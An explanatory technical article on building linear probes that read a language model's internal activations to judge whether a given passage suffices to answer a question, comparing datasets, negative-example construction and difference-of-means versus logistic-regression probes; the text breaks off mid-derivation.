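# Linear probes for whether a context suffices to answer a question: how to build them, and what a single direction can and cannot show

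## What it means for a context to suffice, and what a linear probe reads

Language models often answer questions using a text they are given, such as a contract, a patient's record, or the top results of a search. Sometimes the text doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, and the model writes a confident answer anyway. A linear probe for context sufficiency is a small classifier that estimates whether the text was enough, using numbers taken from inside the model before it starts writing.

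A paragraph in the Wikipedia article on the Endangered Species Act mentions a 1929 act to conserve migratory birds, a 1937 treaty that banned the killing of gray whales and right whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A reader can learn from it which whales the treaty protected, but not what the treaty was called. The question about the treaty's name comes from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset described in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). Paid crowdworkers wrote more than 50,000 questions for it that look answerable from a paragraph but are not. Each of these questions has a decoy in the text, a plausible but wrong answer. Here the decoy is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", the name of a law mentioned in the same sentence as the treaty.

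### A definition of sufficiency

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition that fits this case best. A question Q and a context C form a sufficient pair exactly when some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C. A plausible answer must be the right kind of thing, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Rajpurkar and colleagues also call their decoys "plausible answers". The decoy is the right kind of thing, but nothing in the paragraph makes it the treaty's name, so the condition "given the information in C" rules it out.

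The definition needs no reference answer, so one can apply it to a live system, where nobody yet has the answer. Under this definition, a context can also be sufficient but wrong. If the paragraph had given a false name for the treaty, it would have been sufficient to answer the second question.

Joren and colleagues add rules for harder cases. A reader may combine facts but may not invent a link between them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. If a context supports several answers, it must also contain enough information to choose among them. "Ali lives in Paris" leaves Ali's country uncertain, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a further sentence about taking the train from Paris to Marseille resolves the ambiguity. The reader must already know that trains do not run from Texas to France, so the definition allows some ordinary background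 knowledge, and it takes judgement to decide where background ends and missing information begins. People and machines can make that judgement fairly consistently. On 115 deliberately difficult pairs with hand-made labels, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched the label 93% of the time. A crude check for whether the reference answer appears in the context matched 81%.

A model can answer correctly from an insufficient context and incorrectly from a sufficient one. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. A guess at a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, and a model sometimes happens to choose the intended interpretation of an ambiguous question. Models also failed to combine the facts in some contexts that contained everything they needed. A probe trained on labels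 for whether the model answered correctly therefore predicts correctness rather than sufficiency.

A model can also answer correctly from memory when the context is insufficient. The 1937 treaty, for example, is called the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling, and a model trained on text containing that name may produce it. Joren and colleagues attributed to memory most of the correct answers that the context did not support, though some remained after they removed every question the model could answer without context. One way to reduce this problem is to use texts that no model can have seen. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, included RepLiQA, a dataset whose human-written reference documents cover material absent from the web.

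There are also questions that nobody can answer. Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected 1,032 of them, including whether people invented or discovered mathematics, and kept only those that three annotators independently judged unanswerable. The question about the treaty's name is different, because a second article would answer it. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, examined 800 questions labelled unanswerable in datasets that pair each question with a single Wikipedia article, to see which ones other sources could answer. Some factual questions had answers on the web, but the retrieval step had missed the right article.

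The literature uses "unanswerable" for several kinds of question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three: the question omits something (a mathematics problem with a quantity missing), the context omits something, or no one knows the answer. A model should hold back in all three cases, but that is no reason to expect the same internal signal in each. Context sufficiency concerns only the second case.

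### From a prompt to one number

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so at any depth a token's vector is the original plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

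Every token has its own residual stream, and parts of each layer called attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's. In a model that writes from left to right, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last prompt token's vector can draw on the whole passage and the whole question. The person building a probe chooses a token and a layer, which together are called the read-out position. The vector at that position is the activation.

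A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The usual formal version, as in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), also adds a constant and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1. The language model itself stays unchanged. Seen as geometry, the list of weights is a direction in the space of activations, and the weighted sum is the projection onto it: how far the activation lies along that direction. (Strictly, it is that distance when the direction has length 1.)

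Suppose the residual stream had three coordinates and the probe's direction were (0.6, 0, −0.8). If the question about the whales gives the activation (2, 5, −1), its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 5 + (−0.8) × (−1) = 2.0. If the question about the treaty's name gives (1, 5, 2), its score is 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 5 + (−0.8) × 2 = −1.0. The middle coordinate is the largest in both activations, but it contributes nothing to the scores because the direction is 0 there. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies the first context as sufficient and the second as insufficient. Here a higher score means that the context suffices. Lavi and colleagues reverse the sign of the direction, so a higher score means that the question is unanswerable.

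The threshold is chosen separately from the direction, so most papers report a measure that doesn't depend on it. This measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen sufficient example scores above a randomly chosen insufficient one. Suppose three sufficient examples score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3, and two insufficient ones score 0.6 and −1.0. The sufficient example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.3 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy does depend on the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 classifies three of the five examples correctly, and a threshold of 0 classifies four correctly. Adding 10 to every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but either threshold would then classify all five examples as sufficient.

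In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) compute a direction in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, by subtracting the average activation of insufficient examples from the average of sufficient ones. Scoring contexts along this direction, with a separate threshold for each of four datasets, classified 82.5% of them correctly on average. Asking the same model whether its passage was enough gave 71.3%.

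### Why a direction might be enough

Individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that interact with it, and get a model that behaves identically. Interpretability researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes as the view that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, how far an activation lies along a concept's direction indicates how strongly the concept applies.

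*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the term "linear representation hypothesis" covers several different claims. One is that switching a concept on moves the activation by a roughly constant vector. Another, known as superposition, is that the activation is a sum of many feature vectors, each with its own coefficient. A third is that the concept can be decoded from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, and a linear probe that works is evidence for this claim.

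A probe's weights do not automatically give the direction in which to push an activation to make a context look sufficient to the model. The weights and the push, or displacement, are easy to confuse because both are lists of the same length, but they change differently when the model's coordinates are rescaled. Suppose someone rewrites a model so that the first coordinate takes twice its old values, with a correction further on so that the output stays the same. The first entry of the displacement doubles, while the first weight of the probe has to halve to keep the score the same. A probe and a displacement that pointed the same way before the rewrite can therefore point different ways after it.

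A linear representation can need more than one direction. Yao and colleagues cite work on days of the week and months, which some models lay out in a circle, so the computation needs two dimensions. Sufficiency may not fit on a single direction either, because a context can fall short in different ways: it can lack a name, lack a link in a chain of facts, or leave an ambiguity unresolved. Even a very accurate probe shows only what information the activations hold. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls such results largely descriptive because they do not explain why a deep nonlinear network should end up with anything a weighted sum can recover.

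### Where the question came from

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, asked whether a model that invents an answer still encodes that the question is unanswerable. They used three instruction-tuned models: Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions (real Google queries) and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs.

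Slobodkin and colleagues first compared two prompts. One only asked for an answer, while the other also told the model what to reply if the question was unanswerable, which hinted that it might be. They counted every attempted answer, right or wrong, as a verdict of "answerable" and every abstention as a verdict of "unanswerable". They scored these verdicts by F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. On SQuAD, the hint raised Flan-UL2's F1 from 46.3 to 92.3. On questions that did have an answer, however, the hint reduced the match with the reference answers by 8.3% on average.

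The probe is a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, fitted to the last layer's activations at the first generated token for 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable training questions from each dataset. With only 800 examples and several thousand coordinates, a linear classifier can usually separate its training set whatever the labels are, so only the scores on unseen questions are informative. The table compares those scores with the scores of the models' own verdicts. Its last column gives the F1 of a rule that always abstains, which follows from the number of answerable and unanswerable questions in each test set.

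| Dataset | Model | Replies, plain prompt | Replies, with hint | Probe, plain prompt | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Flan-T5-xxl | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 66.7 |
| | OPT-IML | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | Flan-T5-xxl | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 81.6 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 81.6 |
| | OPT-IML | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
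| MuSiQue | Flan-T5-xxl | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 57.4 |
| | Flan-UL2 | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 57.4 |
| | OPT-IML | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 | 57.4 |

The main result is that the probes identify unanswerable questions better than the model's replies to a plain prompt do. Flan-UL2 answered SQuAD questions that a weighted sum of its own activations could flag as unanswerable. The evidence is weakest on Natural Questions, even though the gap looks widest there. About 69% of those test questions are unanswerable, so always abstaining scores 81.6, and the probes beat that by only 4 to 6 points. On SQuAD and MuSiQue, they beat always abstaining by 16 to 24 points, which is much stronger evidence.

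The hint column shows that on SQuAD, all three models did slightly better with the hint in the prompt than the probe did, so changing the prompt would have been enough to get a detector for those questions. On MuSiQue the probe did better, by 21 points for OPT-IML.

As a control, Slobodkin and colleagues fitted the same classifier to the initial embedding of the same token, before the first layer. Its F1 under the plain prompt ranged from 15 to 48. This shows that the signal arises as the model processes the prompt, but it cannot show that the signal is sufficiency. The initial embedding contains no information about the passage or the question, so it would also lack a shallow cue such as the number of words they share.

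Other observations were consistent with this. When the decoding procedure kept several candidate replies, the rejected ones often included an abstention. When Slobodkin and colleagues compressed the activations to three dimensions for plotting, the unanswerable questions for which the model had made up answers lay between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had correctly declined. They also tried erasing the linear signal from one model to see whether its behaviour would change.

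Researchers have since repeated and extended this work on newer models. Lavi and colleagues used Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B in 2025, and Kamiński and colleagues used six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families in 2026. In the 2026 experiments, probes tested on held-out items from each probe's training dataset averaged an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model, over a mix of mathematics problems, passages and questions with no known answer.

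The gap between activations and behaviour has also persisted. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes a score, taken at the last input position, whose sign matched the model's eventual choice to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases on average. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs from 0.640 to 0.913, yet the models still gave answers that their passages did not support. Both can happen because a score can rank questions well even if the model's cut-off, at zero, leaves many unanswerable ones on the answering side.

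## Building the sufficient and insufficient examples

A probe is fitted to two sets of examples, not to a definition of sufficiency. The fitting procedure finds a direction along which one set scores higher than the other, and any consistent difference between the sets can supply that direction. If the insufficient contexts are shorter, or come with oddly worded questions, a probe can reach a high AUROC from length or wording alone. The sufficient examples are similar across datasets (a question and a passage that answers it), so the concept the probe measures depends mostly on the insufficient examples.

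### Where the negatives come from

SQuAD 2.0 has answerable and unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs. One passage says that in England, Norman architecture followed Anglo-Saxon and came before Early Gothic. The unanswerable question asks which style came after Early Gothic. The question matches the passage in topic and vocabulary, and the passage lists styles in order, but it stops at Early Gothic. Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowdworkers write the unanswerable questions because automatically generated ones were too easy to identify. A system that scored 86% F1 on the earlier version of SQuAD, in which every question had an answer, scored 66% on SQuAD 2.0.

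Answerable and unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 share the same paragraphs, so the passage alone is a poor predictor of the label. The wording of the questions could still differ, because crowdworkers wrote the unanswerable ones specifically to be unanswerable. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* with a classifier that used only the words of the question. Its AUROC was 0.558, where chance is 0.5, so question wording alone is a poor predictor too.

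Building examples from Natural Questions takes more steps. Slobodkin and colleagues took their positive examples from questions for which annotators had marked both a short answer and the paragraph containing it. For a negative, they paired the question with a different paragraph from the same Wikipedia article, choosing the one closest in meaning according to a sentence-embedding model. In one of these negatives, the question is when the NBA added the three-point line, and the passage describes a soccer league that also used a three-point line.

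Choosing a similar paragraph stops a probe from succeeding on topic alone, but it leaves other cues. Annotators chose the positive paragraphs and a similarity search chose the negative ones, so the two sets may differ in how closely the passage resembles the question. The questions themselves may also differ. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) examined 100 queries marked as unanswerable in Natural Questions and found that 20% were not questions at all, such as "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour". Such a query has no short answer, so it can enter the data only as a negative, and a probe can predict its label from the wording alone.

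One of MuSiQue's multi-step questions asks which county Ye Rongguang was born in. One paragraph in the context says that Ye was born in Wenzhou, and another places a church in Yongjia County, near Wenzhou. To make an insufficient example, Slobodkin and colleagues kept some of the paragraphs needed to answer a question and replaced each of the others with the most similar paragraph that did not supply the missing fact. This keeps the context on topic and roughly the same length. However, the paragraphs in a sufficient example usually share a linking name (here, Wenzhou), which a substitute paragraph may lack. A probe could therefore separate the two kinds of example by detecting whether the paragraphs are linked, even if it does not detect whether they answer the question.

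The dataset labels the Ye Rongguang example answerable, but the context is arguably insufficient. A church's county does not establish the county where someone was born, and the definition of sufficiency above rules out inventing that link. Long contexts can also make labels wrong if the software cuts off the end of the input, because an example labeled "answerable" can lose a supporting paragraph. Luo and colleagues avoided this by putting the supporting paragraphs first.

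The documents in *RepLiQA* (2024) are invented, so a model cannot answer questions about them from memory. A typical question is which event the Greenleaf Cafe organises for the fitness initiative in the town of Newville (the answer is "Saturday Morning Miles"). The annotation rules require each question to contain details that tie it to its document, and each answer to come from that document, not from outside knowledge.

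But RepLiQA still allows another shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found that the words of the question alone predicted the dataset's labels with an AUROC of 0.982. They also fitted a classifier to only the word counts of the question and the document, and it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.953. A probe that scores 0.99 on RepLiQA may therefore be detecting a simple feature such as length.

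### Pairs that share a passage or a question

Pairing an answerable and an unanswerable question on the same passage rules out cues from the passage alone. Zhang and colleagues built their SQuAD test set this way, taking four paragraphs from each of 164 articles and one question of each kind per paragraph, for 1,312 examples. A score that depends only on the passage is the same for both members of a pair, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, assembled 800 such pairs from SQuAD 2.0. They kept these separate from questions that break a formal rule, such as dividing by zero, and from questions with a false premise, because each kind needs a different sort of matched pair.

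If the sufficient and insufficient versions have the same question, a probe can't use its wording to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues built a small set of such pairs. In one, the context describes an interview with a teenager and a middle-aged man about new technology, and the question is who found adapting to it too exhausting. The sufficient version adds a sentence saying it was the middle-aged man, while the insufficient version adds one saying that each of them carried a small notebook. Both prompts are 143 tokens long with Qwen2.5-7B's tokenizer.

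Even with the question and length held fixed, the sufficient and insufficient contexts differed in vocabulary. A classifier using only the individual words of the context reached a balanced accuracy above 0.989 after Zhang and colleagues reset its threshold on other scenarios. High scores on this set are therefore weak evidence that a probe relates the context to the question.

Luo and colleagues also kept the question and changed the context, but more crudely. They used αNLI, a test of commonsense reasoning in which each item gives two observations and asks which of two explanations fits them better. To make the insufficient examples, they replaced both observations with unrelated text. A difference-of-means direction already separated the original items from the altered ones at layer 11, with an AUROC of 0.905. They think this layer is too early for a judgement of sufficiency to have formed,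 and that the direction detects a surface trace of the edit. They did not measure when such a judgement forms, but another of their experiments supports this explanation.

In that experiment, Luo and colleagues also used the direction fitted on αNLI to score two other kinds of negative. It separated them from the positives almost perfectly when whole passages were replaced in BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions) and RepLiQA, with an AUROC of 0.98–1.00. It did little better than chance, at 0.56–0.68, when only the sentence containing the answer was deleted from a RepLiQA document. Some of the deleted answers may have appeared elsewhere in the document, so label noise may explain part of the second result. Luo and colleagues dropped both sets as benchmarks.

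Constructed negatives were more useful with a larger model. Luo and colleagues fitted directions on αNLI and on HellaSwag (a test of choosing how a passage continues), using replaced text as negatives. They then scored these directions on datasets with their own answerability labels. The table compares the directions' AUROCs with those of directions fitted on MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0.

| Direction fitted on | Negatives | SQuAD 2.0, 1.5B model | RepLiQA, 1.5B model | SQuAD 2.0, 7B model | RepLiQA, 7B model |
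|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | replaced text | 0.648 | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| HellaSwag | replaced text | 0.648 | 0.480 | 0.930 | 0.905 |
| MuSiQue | dataset's own | 0.865 | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.969 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | dataset's own | 0.863 | 0.941 | 0.932 | 0.961 |

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the directions from replaced text did slightly worse than guessing on RepLiQA. In Qwen2.5-7B, the HellaSwag direction did almost as well on SQuAD 2.0 as SQuAD's own direction. One explanation is that the larger model represents unrelated text and missing answers more similarly, but these scores cannot confirm it. The cues in RepLiQA's questions are also a reason to read its columns with caution.

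How much damage a shortcut does depends partly on how freely the method can fit it. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to make the same judgement, using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to the model. Across four question-answering datasets, the fine-tuned model's accuracy averaged 91% on the dataset it was trained on and 69% on the others. The accuracy of the difference-of-means direction, with a new threshold for each dataset, fell from 82.5% to 80.2%. Luo and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned model's larger drop to features of the training dataset that the added weights had learned.

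### Keeping the passage or deleting it

The easiest way to make a context insufficient is to delete it. Zhang and colleagues measured what is lost by doing this. They made two versions of each negative training example. The "native" version kept the original passage, for instance a passage about the Eastern Bloc with a question about the Western Bloc. The "empty" version kept the same question, label and prompt but left the passage blank.

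The training was otherwise the same, with the same positive examples, model weights and layer (block 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and block 30 in Gemma-2-9B, counting from zero). Both versions used logistic probes that read the last prompt token. Zhang and colleagues then calibrated both on the same labelled examples and tested them on new articles and documents, with every passage in place at both stages. For SQuAD they averaged the probabilities from six calibrated probes, so those figures do not describe a single direction.

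They scored the probabilities by Brier loss, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 for sufficient, 0 for insufficient). Lower is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25.

| Dataset | Model | Training negatives | AUROC | Brier loss | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Qwen2.5-7B | native | 0.947 | 0.088 | 0.888 |
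| | | empty | 0.923 | 0.106 | 0.864 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | native | 0.934 | 0.099 | 0.867 |
| | | empty | 0.904 | 0.121 | 0.823 |
| RepLiQA | Qwen2.5-7B | native | 0.996 | 0.028 | 0.916 |
| | | empty | 0.984 | 0.047 | 0.853 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | native | 0.992 | 0.042 | 0.868 |
| | | empty | 0.978 | 0.064 | 0.792 |

Native negatives gave better results on every measure, and the confidence intervals for all four AUROC differences exclude zero. Zhang and colleagues decided to compute those intervals after seeing the scores. Their main prespecified test compared Brier loss after combining each probe with the probability the model gave to the abstention reply. Native negatives also gave a lower loss on this test, by 0.085 to 0.095 for Qwen on SQuAD and 0.095 to 0.110 for Gemma.

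Still, a probe trained only on negative examples without passages ranked SQuAD questions with an AUROC above 0.9. It did so well partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the layer using examples with their passages in place. Across four layers in each model, the cross-validated AUROC of the empty-trained probes never fell below 0.998 when the test negatives had no passage. When those negatives kept their passages, it ranged from 0.534 to 0.924. Testing only on empty negatives would have made the probe look nearly perfect at every layer, and could easily have led to choosing a bad one.

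### Why recalibration cannot repair a ranking

A simplified example shows how deleting passages can cause two problems, only one of which recalibration can fix. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. A sufficient context adds 1 to the first, and the presence of any passage adds 3 to the second. A sufficient example is then (1, 3), an empty negative is (0, 0) and a native negative is (0, 3). Subtracting the average negative from the average sufficient example gives the direction (1, 3) with empty negatives and (1, 0) with native ones.

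Along the direction (1, 3), the sufficient example scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 and the empty negative scores 0, so a threshold of 5 separates them. But a native negative scores 9, so the probe classifies it as sufficient, and balanced accuracy falls to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues saw the same drop in early trials at shallower layers, where balanced accuracy was 1.000 against empty negatives and 0.500 against native ones. In the example here, recalibration can fix the error by moving the threshold to 9.5.

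The other problem appears once activations vary. Suppose a native negative has a second coordinate of 3.5. It scores 10.5, above the sufficient example's 10, so no threshold can accept the sufficient example and reject this one. Any recalibration that turns higher scores into higher probabilities keeps the two in the wrong order, so it doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on the order. Along the direction (1, 0), the native negative scores 0 and the sufficient example scores 1, which is the correct order.

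The measurements fit this account. Zhang and colleagues split each Brier loss into a part due to poor calibration and a part due to how well the scores separate the classes. For Qwen on SQuAD, the native probe's loss was 0.018 lower, with about 0.015 of that due to better separation and about 0.002 due to better calibration.

Deleting a passage changes the content, the length and the presence of text at once, so the study's results don't show which of these matters. The interview scenarios help a little, because Zhang and colleagues compared negatives that had no added sentence with negatives that had an irrelevant one, matched in length to the evidence. After they reset the thresholds, Qwen's logistic probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.898 with the shorter negatives and 0.969 with the matched ones. Gemma's reached 0.920 and 0.935, a difference that could be due to chance.

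### What happens to the answers

Better probabilities don't always lead to better answers, so Zhang and colleagues also used the probes to filter the models' answers. Each model wrote one answer to each of the 11,873 questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set, and the filter either kept the answer or replaced it with an abstention. SQuAD's F1 score is based on word overlap with a reference answer for answerable questions, and an abstention gets full marks on unanswerable ones. Zhang and colleagues set each filter's threshold to maximise F1 on 128 other answers.

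| | Qwen, native | Qwen, empty | Gemma, native | Gemma, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 82.70 | 78.71 | 78.85 | 76.92 |
| Exactly correct answers rejected | 558 | 1,060 | 157 | 587 |
| Answers to unanswerable questions rejected | 762 | 864 | 1,159 | 1,450 |

Native negatives raised F1 by 3.99 points for Qwen and 1.93 for Gemma. The gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers (502 for Qwen and 430 for Gemma). The native filters also let through more answers to questions that had no answer (102 for Qwen and 291 for Gemma). At these thresholds, the native filter is the worse choice for Qwen if delivering an unsupported answer is more than about five times as bad as losing a correct one. For Gemma, the break-even ratio is about 1.5. Someone who needs to prevent unsupported answers, say in a medical setting, would have to choose a stricter threshold.

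The 3.99-point gap overstates the native filter's benefit, because the empty filter lowered Qwen's score below the 81.51 it got with no filter. The native filter's lead over no filter was 1.19 points for Qwen, which could be chance. It clearly helped Gemma, whose unfiltered answers scored only 70.65. Filtering by the probability of the abstention reply scored 81.67 for Qwen and 78.12 for Gemma, both within about a point of the native probe.

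### Where the advantage disappears

The advantage of native negatives depends on how one fits the probe. When difference-of-means probes were combined with the abstention probability, empty negatives gave a slightly lower Brier loss than native ones for Gemma on SQuAD (0.108 against 0.111). On RepLiQA they did better in three of the four combinations of model and layer. Even with a logistic probe, the advantage of native negatives vanished at Qwen's last layer on SQuAD. Lavi and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both use difference of means, so the study does not establish that their probes need native negatives. The two-coordinate example shows how the harm can arise, but real activations evidently don't always behave that way.

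The RepLiQA results are also weak evidence about hidden activations, because a classifier that used only word counts, without the language model, also benefited from native negatives. Its Brier loss fell from 0.099 to 0.041, and it beat both native probes in balanced accuracy. It probably benefited because every empty negative has a passage length of zero, which separates the training examples perfectly but is useless when every test example has a passage.

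The RepLiQA test set had 1,020 answerable questions and 260 unanswerable ones, so a method can score well overall while doing poorly on the unanswerable ones. On those alone, the word-count classifier did better than both probes, with a Brier loss of 0.050 against 0.098 for Qwen's probe and 0.138 for Gemma's. On the SQuAD articles, text-only classifiers came close to guessing, with balanced accuracies of 0.506–0.543, so the SQuAD results, unlike the RepLiQA results, are evidence about the models.

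### When the labels are wrong

Carefully constructed examples can still be mislabeled. Lavi and colleagues reviewed 100 examples that their difference-of-means direction had misclassified, with 25 answerable and 25 unanswerable examples each from SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions.

| Reason for the error | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction failed on a sound example | 34 | 19 | 53 |
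| The label was wrong | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| The passage held the answer but did not tie it to the question | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Faulty or ambiguous wording | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The passage needed its title | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Of the 25 misclassified negatives from Natural Questions, 11 had the wrong label, and only about half the errors were clearly due to the direction. One mislabeled example has a question about where in the body the ileum is. The passage describes it as the last part of the small intestine, yet the example is labeled "unanswerable". The method of building negatives makes this mistake more likely because the search picks the paragraph closest to the question among those annotators did not mark. An unmarked paragraph can still answer the question, and the closest one is among the likeliest to do so.

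Some of the other problems are easy to prevent. One SQuAD passage mentions aircraft and car manufacture in "the city", and the question asks about Southampton. Without the article's title, a reader can't tell that the city is Southampton. Including titles in the prompt would fix such cases. Another question asks about a "MAC agent", but the passage mentions an agent of MCA. Strictly, the passage doesn't answer the question, but a reader who assumed a typo would say it does.

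The 26% is a share of the errors, not of the whole dataset. The direction misclassified about a fifth of the Natural Questions examples, and wrong labels explain 18 of the 50 errors checked there, so roughly 7% of that test set is both mislabelled and misclassified. For SQuAD the same estimate is under 3%. Adding these percentages to the direction's accuracy could overstate it, because Lavi and colleagues checked only the errors, and some of the apparent successes may agree with a wrong label.

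Random labeling mistakes in the training set leave a difference-of-means direction unchanged on average, though they lower its measured score if they are also in the test set. Suppose a fraction a of the examples labeled insufficient are really sufficient and otherwise typical. If the true averages of the sufficient and insufficient classes are S and I, the average of the examples labeled insufficient becomes (1 − a)I + aS. Subtracting this from S gives (1 − a)(S − I), which is shorter than the true difference but points the same way.

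The mistakes in Natural Questions are probably not random. They involve passages that annotators passed over, which may answer the question only in passing. Using such passages as negative examples can shift the probe's direction towards distinguishing paragraphs devoted to the answer from those that only mention it.

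## Fitting the direction: difference of means and logistic regression

Two common methods can find a direction that separates the labeled examples. The difference of means subtracts the average activation for insufficient contexts from the average for sufficient ones. Logistic regression looks for the weights that best predict the labels, so it also accounts for how activations vary within each class. It usually scores better on data like the training set, but this advantage can disappear on data where that variation is different.

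### The difference of means

At a given token and layer, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the language model on every training prompt and save the activation h.
2. Average the activations of the sufficient examples to get μ₁, and those of the insufficient examples to get μ₀.
3. Subtract to get Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀.

A new prompt's sufficiency score is the projection of its activation onto Δμ:

s(h) = (h · Δμ) / ‖Δμ‖

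Here h · Δμ is the sum of h's coordinates weighted by those of Δμ, and ‖Δμ‖ is the length of Δμ. Once the token and layer are fixed, the method has no settings to tune. Lavi and colleagues computed each of their directions from 1,200 training examples, half of them answerable.

The formula has no constant term, so a score of zero has no special meaning. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this kind of probe in *The Geometry of Truth* to separate true statements from false ones, after subtracting the whole dataset's average activation. When the classes are the same size, this subtraction puts zero halfway between their average scores, but it doesn't change the ranking of examples.

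### Logistic regression

A logistic probe outputs a probability that the context suffices:

p(h) = σ(w · z + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The vector z is the activation h with each coordinate standardised by subtracting its training average and dividing by its training standard deviation. The fit determines the weights w and the constant b.

The loss on a sufficient example is −log p, and on an insufficient one it is −log(1 − p). A probability of 0.9 therefore costs 0.11 if the context suffices and 2.30 if it does not. The fit minimises

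½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses)

The first term is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights and is stronger when C is small. Standardising the coordinates matters because a coordinate with a small numerical range needs a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty would suppress it for that reason alone.

Logistic regression without a penalty on the weights has no solution when a linear classifier can separate the training set perfectly, because the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Perfect separation is usually possible when there are more coordinates than examples. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That direction depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary.

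Cross-validation is the usual way to choose C:

1. Split the training set into five parts, keeping all questions about one passage in the same part.
2. For each candidate value, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, fit the probe on four parts and measure its AUROC on the fifth. Repeat until each part has served as the test.
3. Take the value with the best average AUROC and refit on the whole training set.

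Each fit should compute averages and standard deviations from only its four training parts, so that no information leaks from the fifth. Zhang and colleagues kept C at 1 instead of searching for a value, and weighted the examples so that both classes counted equally. The choice of C can matter. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026), logistic probes for hallucinated answers averaged an AUROC of 0.928 without a penalty and 0.952 with C at 0.001.

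With matched pairs, one can fit a logistic regression to the difference between the two activations in each pair, which cancels whatever the pair shares. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) does this, without a constant term, for the same statement marked once as correct and once as incorrect. One could do the same with two versions of a passage paired with the same question. Subtracting within pairs doesn't change the difference of means, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

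### How the two are related

At the minimum of the logistic objective, the weights satisfy

w = C × [sum over examples of (y − p) z]

where y is 1 for a sufficient example and 0 for an insufficient one. So the fit adds up sufficient activations and subtracts insufficient ones, counting each in proportion to the error in its predicted probability. Under a very strong penalty, the weights are close to zero and every example gets nearly the same probability. With classes of equal size, the sum is then proportional to the difference of means of the standardised activations. As the penalty weakens, examples with accurate predictions count for less, and the hard ones increasingly determine the direction.

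A second connection shows what the logistic probe is aiming for. Suppose the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, the terms that are quadratic in h cancel, and what remains is linear:

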